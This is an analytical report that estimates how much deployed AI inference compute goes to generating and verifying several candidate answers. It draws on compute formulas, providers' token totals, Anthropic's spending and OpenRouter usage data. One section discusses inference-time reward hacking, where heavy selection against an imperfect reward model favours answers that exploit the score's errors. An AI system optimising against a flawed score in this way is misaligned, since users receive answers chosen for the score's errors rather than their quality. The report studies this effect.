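# How much deployed AI inference compute goes to choosing and checking candidate answers

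## What is being counted, and why it matters

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A developer first trains the model, which sets the billions of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that determine those predictions, and then runs it to answer people's requests. Running a trained model is called inference, and the computation it uses is inference compute. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference at deployment, where a company serves requests, from inference during training, where a developer has a model produce answers in bulk and then trains on the results. This report excludes the compute a developer uses to generate and grade answers for training its next model.

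The simplest AI services generate one answer to each request and send it. In candidate selection, a service generates several answers, scores or tests them, and sends only one. The user sees a single answer either way and usually can't tell which method produced it. Generating the discarded answers and checking the candidates still takes compute, and no provider appears to publish how much of its inference compute it uses for this.

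### Operations and tokens

Models read and write in tokens, which in English text are often words or parts of words. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so a model with P parameters performs about 2P operations per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives this count for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weights coding model, derives the same factor of two. Generating T tokens then takes about 2PT operations, the formula that *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses to compare ways of using inference compute. A 1,000-token answer from a model with 70 billion parameters therefore takes about 140 trillion operations. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of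 the network, so P counts only the parameters in use.

The rule leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention adds compute per token that grows with the length of the text so far. In the architecture that Kaplan and colleagues analysed, the ratio of this added compute to the 2P term is the text length divided by twelve times the model's internal width. They mostly worked with texts of 1,024 tokens, so they could ignore it. At a width of 8,000, the two amounts become equal at 96,000 tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model. Many recent models use forms of attention that need less compute, so 2PT remains a fair first estimate for ordinary requests, but it can be quite inaccurate for very long ones.

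Providers and their customers mostly count tokens, because tokens appear on the bill. But a token total is a poor measure of compute when it combines models of different sizes. By the 2PT rule, one token from a 70-billion-parameter model takes as many operations as ten tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model.

Input and output tokens also take different amounts of chip time. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) splits inference into prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt once and stores intermediate results, and decode, in which each pass produces one new token. The arithmetic per token is similar, but every decoding pass has to fetch the model's weights from memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out the simplest case, with one chip and short texts. The chip processes a batch of requests together,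 so they share each fetch. Chip time per token is then the longer of two times, the fetch time divided by the number of requests in the batch and the time for one token's arithmetic. For a chip that performs 10^15 operations and reads 3 × 10^12 bytes per second, with weights of two bytes each, the two times are equal at about 330 requests. Below that number the chip waits on memory, and extra candidates can join the batch while adding almost no chip time, although each still takes its full 2PT operations. A share measured in operations can therefore be higher than the same share measured in chip time.

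When many requests begin with the same text, a provider can cache the results of processing it and skip most of the arithmetic the next time, but the usage records still list the cached tokens. Prices give a rough idea of how unequal tokens are. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists a million tokens from Claude Fable 5.2 at $40 for output, $8 for input and $0.20 for cached input, while input to the small Claude Haiku 5.5 starts at $0.10. Prices also reflect margins and market strategy, so the 200-fold gap between Fable's output and cached input doesn't measure the ratio of operations, but it does rule out treating all tokens as equal.

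Generating ten candidates to choose from can take less than ten times the compute of generating one, because the model can process the prompt once for all of them. If processing the prompt takes half the compute of an ordinary request, ten candidates take 0.5 + 10 × 0.5 = 5.5 times the compute of one.

### Candidates and verifiers

Suppose a shop owner asks an assistant for a notice of under sixty words telling customers that the shop will close from 3 to 10 August. The service has its model write ten notices. Each is a candidate, meaning one complete attempt at an answer. If the service generates the ten independently, scores them all and delivers the highest-scoring one, it is using best-of-N, with N = 10.

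A verifier is whatever scores or tests the candidate answers. It can be a few lines of ordinary code that count the words in each notice and check for both dates, just as programmers run a test suite on new code or mathematicians run a proof checker on a formal proof. It can also be a reward model, which is trained to give each notice a number for its quality, or a judge model, which is a language model prompted to compare or grade the notices in words. A judge model might write, for example, that the fourth notice is clearest about the reopening date.

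A service can also choose by vote when answers are short and comparable, as with sums. It generates many solutions and delivers the most common answer. Singhi and colleagues call this method self-consistency and count no verification compute for it, so all of its added compute goes to generating extra candidates.

Synthesis means writing a new answer from several candidates. The service might combine the opening of the third notice with the apology from the seventh and deliver the result as an eleventh. This falls outside candidate selection because the user receives none of the candidates unchanged. In practice, synthesis and selection often give the same answer. In the experiments of *Compute as Teacher* (2025), synthesis departed from the majority vote on only 5–7% of questions. On about 1%, it produced a correct answer when every candidate was wrong, which no selection method can do.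 *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites an earlier finding that synthesised answers often just copy one of the inputs. It is hard to tell from token counts alone whether a model is synthesising an answer or judging the same ten candidates.

An output check examines a single answer rather than comparing candidate answers. The service writes one notice, a classifier checks it for abusive or dangerous content, and the service either sends it or withholds it.

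The term "best-of-N" can mislead readers of this literature. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues use it for the result with a perfect verifier, one that already knows the right answer. GPT-4o (an older OpenAI model) averaged 48.1% correct on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and scored 74.2% when such a verifier picked from five attempts. The second figure is an upper bound on what a deployed service could get by choosing among those attempts, because its verifier makes mistakes.

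Selection can also be provider-side, running inside the model provider's service, or customer-side, where the customer's software calls the model several times and keeps one reply. Customer-side calls may look like unrelated requests in the provider's logs, so even the provider may not know the full share of compute that goes to selection.

### Why the share matters

Selecting among candidate answers changes what people receive without changing the model. A good verifier can help by rejecting bad answers. But its score only approximates what people want, and the more candidates it ranks, the more likely it is that the winner was chosen because of an error in the score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item. The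 general principle is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable when it becomes a target. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) showed the effect with every candidate drawn from the same unchanged model. When a reward model chose the answer, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. On the reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The model had three billion parameters and the reward model was small, so the results show that the effect is real but are little guide to its size in a commercial service. The theorem in Khalaf and colleagues' paper also allows true quality to improve steadily as the number of candidates grows, although their abstract calls the rise and fall inevitable.

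If selection takes a negligible share of inference compute, then training mostly determines deployed behaviour, and studying single answers from the model is a reasonable way to study the product. If the share is large, the answers the verifier favours and the errors it misses also affect that behaviour, although how much selection changes answers depends more on the number of candidates, N, and on the verifier than on the amount of compute used.

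### Where the boundary runs

Candidate selection means using a score, test or judgment to choose among two or more complete attempts at the same task. Several common practices use extra compute, or involve what people call verification, but don't meet this definition.

The most important exclusion is the single long chain of thought. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, and within that text a model may try an approach, check it, drop it and start again. This resembles selection, but it is one continuous piece of work, and no separate verifier ranks finished answers. It would also be hard to measure, because an outside observer would have to decide, passage by passage, which tokens were "checking". Singhi and colleagues note that the compute such a model puts into finding and verifying a solution inside its own reasoning cannot be controlled, and they treat these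 models separately. The exclusion is open to argument, since a count of all compute used for reconsidering would include these tokens and give a far larger share. But Goodhart's law applies differently here. Any flaws in the training score are already reflected in the weights, and generating one more chain of thought does not optimize further against a score. If a service runs ten chains and has a reward model pick one, that is selection, and each chain counts as a candidate.

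A lead model can assign parts of a job to subagents, which may be copies of the same model or different models. To plan a trip, for example, one subagent might look up train times, another compare hotels and a third draft the itinerary. Together they can use many times as many tokens as a single answer, but this isn't selection, because their results are combined. It is selection if the lead model gives three subagents the same job and keeps only one result.

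The terminology is most misleading for speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. Engineers call this verification, and the rejected tokens use compute, but the large model is checking fragments of one answer to save time. In the standard form, the acceptance rule gives the final text the same probabilities as if the large model had written every token alone, so the check doesn't favor any answer.

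Output checks fail the test because they don't choose between candidate answers. Including them by mistake could still make up most of the total. A classifier that reads every answer and takes 5% as much compute as generating it would use nearly 5% of all inference compute. However, if the service generates another answer when the check blocks one, the check begins to work as a verifier.

The count includes retrying until the tests pass. A coding system writes a program, runs the test suite and, if the program fails, discards it and writes another. Although the attempts come one after another, the tests still determine which one the user gets. The number of attempts, N, now depends on chance. If each attempt independently has a one in four chance of passing, the service needs four on average. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) describe the same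 procedure and estimate that repeated sampling could make good use of up to a million times more inference compute when solutions are easy to check, as with code and formal proofs, and about thirty times more when they are hard to check.

A coding agent that reads a test failure and repairs its existing program is harder to classify. Balachandran and colleagues study a version of this process, in which a critic comments on a wrong answer and the model tries again. The cleanest rule is to count each complete version the agent tests as a candidate and to exclude the edits made along the way. People could reasonably choose a different rule, and because coding agents run tests constantly, that choice could change the total considerably.

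### From requests to a share

Let an ordinary request take one unit of compute. A fraction p of requests, the affected-request share, goes through selection, and each of those takes m units. The number m is the compute multiple. For best-of-N it follows from the number of candidates and the verification cost ratio v, which is the compute spent checking one candidate divided by the compute spent generating it:

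m = N(1 + v)

Singhi and colleagues use a formula of the same form, where v is the number of checks per candidate times the length of each check relative to the candidate. The ratio v can be tiny for a reward model that reads each answer once and above 1 for a judge that reasons at length.

Average compute per request is (1 − p) + pm, which simplifies to 1 + p(m − 1). An affected request would have taken one unit in any case, so selection adds m − 1 units to it: N − 1 extra candidates and N checks. Dividing what selection adds by the total gives the selection share:

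S = p(m − 1) / [1 + p(m − 1)]

Suppose there are 10,000 requests, with p = 1%, N = 10 and v = 0.1, so m = 11. The 9,900 ordinary requests take 9,900 units and the 100 affected ones take 1,100, for a total of 11,000. Verification takes 100 of those units and the extra candidates take 900.

| What goes in the numerator | Units | Share of inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Verification alone | 100 | 0.9% |
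| Extra candidates and verification (S) | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| Everything spent on affected requests | 1,100 | 10% |

Only 1% of this imaginary provider's responses involve selection, but those requests use a tenth of its compute. Checking alone uses under 1%, so an engineer could correctly report either share of compute, depending on whether they counted the whole request or only the checking.

Different uses of selection can also produce the same S. Best-of-10 on 1% of requests gives 9.1%, as does a multiple of 2 on 10% of requests or a multiple of 101 on 0.1% of requests. The multiple of 2 affects a hundred times as many responses as the multiple of 101, but puts far less selection pressure on the verifier's score. S does set an upper limit on p. Selection needs at least two candidates, so unless they share a long prompt, m is at least 2 and p is at most S/(1 − S).

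The formula assumes that affected requests would use an average amount of compute without selection. This is doubtful, since a provider has most reason to use selection on hard problems with long answers. If each request in the affected 1% would have taken ten units without selection, the total rises to 20,900 units, of which selection takes 10,000. Selection's share goes from 9.1% to 48%, with p, N and v unchanged. A quoted share therefore means little unless we know what the numerator includes, which practices count as selection, and whether the unit is tokens, operations or chip time.

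## Token totals and inference spending that providers publish

Some providers publish figures that approximate total inference compute, the denominator of the selection share. Google announces how many tokens its models process, and Anthropic disclosed its computing costs when it filed to go public in 2026.

### Google's totals

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announces the company's monthly token total at company events. *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) puts the total at over 3.2 quadrillion tokens in May 2026, up from roughly 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion in 2024. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* reports 980 trillion in mid-2025 and 1.3 quadrillion that October.

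Google also reports tokens per minute for its APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software calls its models. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) gave a rate of 7 billion. Pichai (2026) gave 16 billion in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, up from 10 billion the quarter before, and Pichai (2026) gave about 22 billion in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Rijo (2026) reported nearly 32 billion by October 2026 in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The monthly API figures below multiply these rates by the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month.

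| Date | All Google tokens per month | API tokens per minute | API tokens in 30 days | API share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9.7 trillion | – | – | – |
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | – | – | – |
| Mid-2025 | 980 trillion | – | – | – |
| October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion | 7 billion | 302 trillion | 23% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | – | 10 billion | 432 trillion | – |
| April 2026 | – | 16 billion | 691 trillion | – |
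| May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion | 19 billion | 821 trillion | 26% |
| July 2026 | – | 22 billion | 950 trillion | – |
| October 2026 | – | nearly 32 billion | 1.38 quadrillion | – |

The last column assumes that Google counts tokens the same way in both figures. If it does, about three-quarters of its tokens in May 2026 came from outside the API. Fortune (2026) described the whole total as consumption by customers, which could mislead readers who take "customers" to mean companies that pay by the token.

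Some of the rest is Google's own work. Pichai said in May that the company's internal AI developer tools were processing more than three trillion tokens a day, up from half a trillion in March. That is about 90 trillion a month, or 3% of the total if the total includes these internal tokens.

Excluding the API and developer tools leaves about 2.3 quadrillion tokens a month. AI Overviews, the summaries in Google Search, had over 2.5 billion monthly users at the time. That is about 900,000 tokens per user per month, or 30,000 a day, far more than most people type or read. So most of these tokens are probably things users never see, such as the web pages being summarized, hidden reasoning, and instructions that the service repeats with every request. The total is large enough to include many discarded candidate answers too, but we can't tell from it whether it includes any.

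### What the token counts include

Pichai calls tokens a great proxy for the scale at which people are adopting AI. The Decoder had objected to this kind of reading when Google announced 1.3 quadrillion. It argued that the number mostly measures computing effort rather than use, because reasoning models generate far more tokens per request than older models did. It cited an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version. The same people could ask the same questions and Google's total would still go up. (The Decoder also thought that growth had slowed, since the total rose by only about 320 trillion between June and October 2025. Over the next seven months it rose by 1.9 quadrillion.)

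The objection is a good one if we want to know how many people use AI. Here we want to know about computing effort, which the totals measure only roughly because some tokens take far more compute than others. The cost of an answer also changes over time. Pichai said in April 2026 that Google had cut the cost of core AI responses in Search by more than 30% since upgrading to Gemini 3.

A bigger problem for this report is that the 17-fold rise in tokens per request could come from generating more candidates as well as from longer reasoning. If Google had kept the old model, generated 17 candidates for each request and discarded 16, the total would have grown by roughly as much.

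The growth in Google's token total is weak evidence that Google did not move a large part of its traffic to best-of-N between May 2025 and May 2026. The total rose 6.7-fold in that time, and Pichai said that daily requests in the Gemini app rose more than sevenfold. If requests to Google's other products grew about as fast, the average request took about as many tokens at the end of the year as at the start. However, shorter reasoning could have hidden an increase in the number of candidates. The comparison also does not show how much selection Google was already using in May 2025.

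In his remarks of April, May and July 2026, Pichai didn't separate input tokens from output tokens, or hidden reasoning from the answers users read, and he didn't mention discarded candidates or verifier calls. The total depends partly on where Google counts tokens. A count on its servers would include every candidate, while a count of billed tokens would leave out any candidates that Google generates and discards at its own expense. In the second case, a selection share of 50% would mean that Google's servers process twice as many tokens as it announced.

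The scope of the API rate is a little clearer. In April 2026 Pichai described it as tokens processed "via direct API use by our customers", which suggests that it excludes Google's own products. It should include selection that customers run themselves, because that consists of ordinary API calls.

More recently, NDTV Profit's *Gemini Usage Hits All-Time High, Gemini 4 Neon Crosses 100 Trillion Tokens* reported that one model, Gemini 4 Neon, processed over 100 trillion API tokens within two weeks of its launch in November 2026, or about 5 billion a minute. Neon costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so before any discounts, 100 trillion tokens would cost customers $300 million if they were all input and $1.5 billion if they were all output. The total isn't broken down into input and output, even though every customer's bill is, so it probably can't be used to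 estimate how many tokens went to candidate answers, which may not appear on bills at all.

### Spending at Anthropic and OpenAI

Unlike a token count, a full account of computing costs has to include discarded candidates and verifier calls, because a chip costs the same whether it generates the answer a user receives or one that the service throws away.

Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026 with its S-1, the document a company files with the US market regulator before it sells shares to the public. Its compute and infrastructure bill for the first half of the year was $8.95 billion. As Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) explains, compute here means the chips, data centres and power for both training models and running them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) divides up the bill,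 partly with its own estimates:

| Anthropic's compute, in billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All workloads | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | 1.20 | 5.93 |

The denominator should include free use of Claude as well as paid use. Together they come to at most $3.02 billion in the first half of 2026, or 34% of Anthropic's compute spending, down from 49% a year earlier. Selection for Anthropic's users therefore can't have taken more than about a third of the company's compute spending, though it could have been any share of inference spending alone. If it took 9.1% of inference spending, as in the earlier example, it would have cost about $275 million in those six months.

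The 34% depends on how Anthropic divides its costs. The company runs its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and, according to Tom's Hardware, doesn't disclose how it decides the split. The line for internal use also combines answers generated to train new models, which we don't count, with employees' everyday use of Claude, which we arguably should. For example, if Claude rewrites an employee's program until the tests pass, that meets our definition of candidate selection, but the cost would go under research.

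The more recent figures cover only combined spending. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). About $5 billion went to short-term capacity, which Anthropic described as significantly more expensive than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Computation therefore probably grew more slowly than spending.

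Spending can also stay the same when Anthropic changes how it uses its chips. The company records the cost of capacity as it becomes available, whether or not customers need it, so generating extra candidates on otherwise idle chips would hardly change its costs. However, few chips may be idle, since the filing describes customer demand as exceeding the available compute. A provider in that position has a good reason to use selection sparingly, because each extra candidate takes capacity that could have served a paying customer.

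By contrast, Anthropic's margins suggest it could afford a lot of selection. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, so it could double the compute behind every paid answer and still keep about 70 cents. But it might have better uses for the chips, and we can't get a value of S from either fact.

Less is public about OpenAI, whose filing for its own listing is confidential. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. They show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. Those payments could cover training as well as inference, so they imply only that OpenAI paid Microsoft at most about $17 billion for inference that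 year.

The published figures differ in what they cover:

| Figure | What it covers | Discarded candidates and verifier calls | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's monthly total | Tokens "across our surfaces", with no split by type | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google's API rate | Customers' direct API use, with no split by type | Customer-side probably included, provider-side unclear | Probably excluded |
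| Anthropic's cost of serving paying customers | Cost of running Claude for them | Included, but not shown separately | Excluded |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | Cost of all workloads | Included, but not shown separately | Included |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | No split between training and inference | Unclear | Unclear |

### Why a total can't give the share

Even if a provider published a total that counted every token from every candidate and every check, we couldn't work out the selection share from it. The two invented providers below each handle 100 billion requests a month. For simplicity, we assume that each uses one model for everything, that every token takes the same compute, and that the verifier reads only the finished answers, not the reasoning behind them.

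| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per month | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens per request without selection | 10,000 | 5,050 |
| Affected-request share, p | 0.1% | 20% |
| Candidates per affected request, N | 10 | 5 |
| Verification cost ratio, v | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Compute multiple, m = N(1 + v) | 11 | 6 |
| Tokens without selection | 1,000 trillion | 505 trillion |
| Tokens that selection adds | 10 trillion | 505 trillion |
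| Total tokens | 1,010 trillion | 1,010 trillion |
| Selection share, S | 1% | 50% |

Provider A's model reasons at length, and the company rarely selects among candidate answers. Provider B's model reasons about half as long, but the company generates five candidates for one request in five. Both would report the same token total, and readers couldn't tell them apart even if the companies also published their request counts.

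Nothing depends on the particular numbers. Let R be the number of requests and t the average number of tokens a request would take without selection. The total is then

T = R × t × [1 + p(m − 1)]

and, using the formula for S from the previous section, this can be rearranged as

R × t = (1 − S) × T

Any total T can fit the equation with any value of S from zero to just below 100%, depending on the amount of ordinary traffic, R × t. Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens could consist of 3.17 quadrillion of ordinary traffic with a selection share of 1%, or 1.6 quadrillion with a share of 50%. The same is true of totals in dollars or chip hours, and of totals for a whole country. Calculating S from any of them requires a separate figure for how much compute the same requests would have taken without selection.

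## What routing statistics show

A provider's token total combines every request into one number. Routing services, which pass requests from customers to models, keep more detailed records because they handle each request separately. One of them, OpenRouter, offers hundreds of models through a single interface and publishes statistics on their use. A customer's software sends OpenRouter a prompt and the name of a model. OpenRouter forwards the prompt to a company that runs the model, then returns the reply to the customer. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, puts OpenRouter's traffic in mid-2026 at about 250 trillion tokens a month. Google's total for May 2026 was about 13 times as large.

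### What OpenRouter records

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. The data cover billions of requests over about two years, and most of the analysis concerns the thirteen months to November 2025. Each record gives the time, the model and provider, the number of input and output tokens, how long the reply took, and whether the request used tools such as web search. The team had no access to the text of prompts or replies.

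The study relies on OpenRouter's topic labels to show what people used the models for. These labels sort requests into subjects such as programming, roleplay and translation. To assign them, the company ran a Google text classifier on about 0.25% of prompts and replies, using at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. It offers discounts to customers who agree to share data for this purpose.

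These labels are little help in identifying candidate selection. If a customer generates two candidates from the same prompt and OpenRouter samples requests independently, the chance that both are sampled is 0.0025 × 0.0025, or one in 160,000. A request's subject also doesn't show whether the request generates or checks an answer. If a customer asks a judge model to compare three translations, the classifier will probably label that request as translation, like the three requests that produced the translations.

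The other fields are more promising. Suppose ten requests from one customer reach the same model within a second, each with exactly 812 input tokens, followed by a request with about 10,000 input tokens and a very short reply. This looks a lot like best-of-10 with a judge model. But someone measuring how much a model's answers vary might produce the same burst of ten, and a customer who checks candidates with a test suite on their own computer would not send the eleventh request. Retrying until the tests pass produces no burst, because the attempts come one after another. So a researcher with the full records could find some likely cases of selection but could not accurately count how many there were.

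### Reasoning models, long prompts and tool calls

Aubakirova and colleagues count input and output tokens together, and they include a model's hidden reasoning in the output. A statistic such as "over half of tokens go to reasoning models" is therefore easy to misread, because it includes all the tokens in requests to those models, most of which may be ordinary input.

For example, suppose a typical request to a reasoning model has 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, of which 600 are reasoning tokens. All 6,000 count toward the reasoning models' total, although only a tenth are reasoning tokens. If these models handled 55% of a platform's tokens, reasoning tokens would make up 5.5% of the platform's total.

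The selection share could be any size in that case, since a single chain of thought doesn't count as selection. A customer who draws ten answers from an older non-reasoning model and keeps the best one is using selection, but adds nothing to the reasoning models' total. A shift toward reasoning models could even reduce selection, if customers who used to sample several short answers now generate one long one.

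Prompt lengths are ambiguous for a similar reason. A judge model has to read the candidates, so its requests have long inputs and short outputs. Ten candidates of 900 tokens each add up to 9,000 input tokens, not counting the judge's instructions. But a request to summarize a report also has a long input and a short output, as does a coding agent's request when it reads a large file before changing one line.

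Tool calls are closer to what we want to measure, because coding agents run test suites through tools. Under the rule in the opening section, each complete version an agent tests counts as a candidate. However, an agent that looks up train times also makes tool calls, and the records show only that a request used tools, not what happened to the results.

Agents also make the token counts hard to interpret because they usually resend the whole conversation at every step. An agent that starts with 2,000 tokens and adds 1,000 at each of 20 steps sends 230,000 input tokens, though it adds only 20,000 to the conversation. The count would be the same whether those steps were 20 attempts at one program, which would involve selection, or 20 different parts of a job, which would not.

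### How Fusion works

OpenRouter sells one product, Fusion, that openly generates several answers to the same prompt. Customers can use it by entering its name in place of a model's. OpenRouter's *Fusion Router* documentation describes the process in detail.

OpenRouter gives a customer's question to a main model, which can answer directly or call a panel of three other models. The panel models answer the question in parallel, each with access to web search. An analyst model then compares their answers and lists where they agree, where they contradict each other, what only some of them cover, and what they all missed. The main model reads this analysis and writes the final answer. Panel members and the analyst can't call panels of their own, so there is only one round.

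OpenRouter's *Fusion* page gives a slightly different account, in which a judge model both compares the answers and writes the final one. In both accounts, the customer receives newly written text, so Fusion synthesizes an answer rather than selecting a candidate.

Fusion is still a boundary case, because it uses nearly the same computation as best-of-3 with a judge model, and its final answer may closely follow one panel member's. It is therefore worth measuring, as long as we keep its total separate from the total for selection itself.

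OpenRouter tells customers to expect a request that uses the default panel of three to cost roughly four to five times as much as a single completion. If cost tracks compute here, the compute multiple m is between 4 and 5, and the extra answers and the comparison use 75–80% of the request's compute. Requests that the main model answers directly don't have this overhead.

The product page gives two conflicting descriptions of the billing. In one passage, OpenRouter prices a request as the sum of the panel's completions and the judge's. In the FAQ, it says it bills each request at the price of "the model that serves it". The sum is more likely to be correct because it fits the fourfold to fivefold cost in the documentation. The FAQ answer closely resembles OpenRouter's description of its Auto Router, which chooses a single model, so it may be standard text that the company didn't adapt for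 Fusion.

### How much traffic Fusion gets

On 22 November 2026, OpenRouter listed these token counts for the models that Fusion used:

| Model | Tokens | Share of Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.5 billion | 21.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 887.5 million | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 791.0 million | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 630.9 million | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 510.6 million | 7.5% |
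| Others | 2.5 billion | 36.8% |
| Total | about 6.8 billion | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Luna is not in any of the three preset panels the page lists. Many customers may choose their own panels, or Luna may often serve as the main model or the analyst.

OpenRouter doesn't state what period the counts on the page cover. They can't cover the whole time since Fusion's launch in June, because OpenRouter had listed a higher total, about 8.5 billion, on 30 October, and a running total never falls. The company's rankings use periods of one, seven and thirty days, and some of its model pages show weekly token counts, so a week is the most natural guess.

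OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* can provide the denominator. In its data through 9 September 2026, the ten most used models processed 80.1 trillion tokens in total, ranging from 19.7 trillion for Tencent's Hy4 preview to 3.27 trillion for GLM 5.3. The table could cover one day, a week or thirty days. One day is implausible because these ten models would then process about 2,400 trillion tokens a month, nearly ten times Asplund's estimate for the entire platform.

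We can check whether the ranking covers a week or thirty days by comparing it with Asplund's daily figures for four Chinese developers. The last two columns below show the total for each developer's models in the top ten, divided by seven and by thirty.

| Developer | Asplund, tokens per day | Ranking per day, if it covers a week | Ranking per day, if it covers 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 0.57 trillion |
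| Tencent | 1.8 trillion | 3.3 trillion | 0.78 trillion |
| Xiaomi | 0.76 trillion | 0.60 trillion | 0.14 trillion |
| Z.ai | 0.57 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 0.52 trillion |
| All four | 6.1 trillion | 8.6 trillion | 2.0 trillion |

Overall, Asplund's figures fit better if the ranking covers a week rather than thirty days. Z.ai is the exception, but its figure is for the older model GLM-5.2, while the ranking includes two versions of GLM 5.3. If the ranking covered thirty days, the four developers would have lost about two-thirds of their daily traffic while the platform was growing quickly. The evidence for a week is good but not conclusive, because Asplund's numbers are estimates from a slightly earlier date.

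Fusion's tokens as a percentage of the top ten's would be as follows, after adjusting both to the same length of time:

| Period covered by Fusion's 6.8 billion | Ranking covers a week | Ranking covers 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.06% | 0.26% |
| One week | 0.009% | 0.04% |
| 30 days | 0.002% | 0.009% |

The least favourable combination gives 0.26%, or 0.32% with the higher October figure. If both numbers cover a week, as seems most likely, Fusion accounts for less than one token in 10,000. The true percentages should be a little lower because the denominator omits every model below tenth place.

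The two figures are more than ten weeks apart, but this matters little because the worst case would reach 1% only if OpenRouter's traffic had fallen by about three-quarters between September and November.

Fusion's listed total may also be incomplete. OpenRouter's *Changelog* (2026) announced Fusion in May as a tool that customers can attach to a model of their choice, and the total may leave out requests made that way. Fusion appeared under its own name a month later. A faster version has its own listing and usage records. If Fusion's listed total and the top ten's total both cover a week, Fusion's total use would have to be more than 100 times the listed amount to reach 1% of the top ten's tokens.

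Converting tokens to compute adds more uncertainty. Fusion makes heavy use of models such as Claude Opus 5, while several of the top-ranked models are small and cheap. If the average Fusion token took ten times as many operations as the average token in the ranking, the worst case would rise to about 2.5% and the most likely case to nearly 0.1%.

These figures suggest little demand for ready-made panels at four to five times the usual cost, even among customers who could try one by changing a single line of code. We can't conclude that the same customers rarely use selection, because someone who wants the best of five programs can pick it with a short script and a test suite instead of Fusion.

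### Traffic to "pro" models

OpenAI sells slower and more expensive "pro" versions of some models. According to its *GPT-5.5 Pro* page, the model "uses more compute to think harder". OpenAI's service may be generating several candidate answers and choosing among them, or producing one longer chain of thought, so pro traffic doesn't necessarily involve selection.

OpenRouter carries little GPT-5.5 Pro traffic. In late May 2026, OpenRouter's *GPT-5.5 Pro* page listed 3.22 billion tokens a week, and its *GPT-5.5* page listed 549 billion for the ordinary version. The pro version had about 0.6% of the two models' combined tokens. By 9 June its weekly volume had fallen to 2.88 billion. Asplund's figure of 250 trillion tokens a month is about 58 trillion a week, and 2.88 billion is 0.005% of that. Against the September ranking, which we also used for Fusion, the share is 0.004% if the ranking covers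 a week and 0.015% if it covers thirty days.

However, these counts might not include discarded candidates. GPT-5.5 Pro's listed price per token was six times GPT-5.5's. If the whole difference paid for uncounted tokens from the same model, Pro's share of the two models' compute would be 3.4% instead of 0.6%.

GPT-5.5 Pro probably accounts for a smaller share of requests than of tokens. OpenRouter describes the newer GPT-5.6 Sol Pro as the same model as GPT-5.6 Sol, run in a mode that uses far more reasoning tokens per request. If a GPT-5.5 Pro request also used more tokens, say five times as many as an ordinary request, 0.6% of tokens would correspond to about 0.1% of requests.

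Some pro traffic comes from Fusion, which used 791 million tokens of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro according to the November table. If pro mode does generate several candidates internally, those Fusion requests would include a selection step within the synthesis. Adding Fusion's total to the pro total would count those 791 million tokens twice.

Anyone with an OpenRouter key can use its Data API to download the daily token totals behind its rankings, going back to January 2025. The data name only the 50 largest public models each day and combine the rest into one row called "other". GPT-5.5 Pro processes 2.88 billion tokens a week, or about 0.4 billion a day. The tenth-largest model in September processed between 109 and 467 billion a day, depending on the period that the ranking covers, so a pro model with GPT-5.5 Pro's volume would probably be counted in the "other" row. The fiftieth-largest model's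 total is still an upper limit for any public model in that row.

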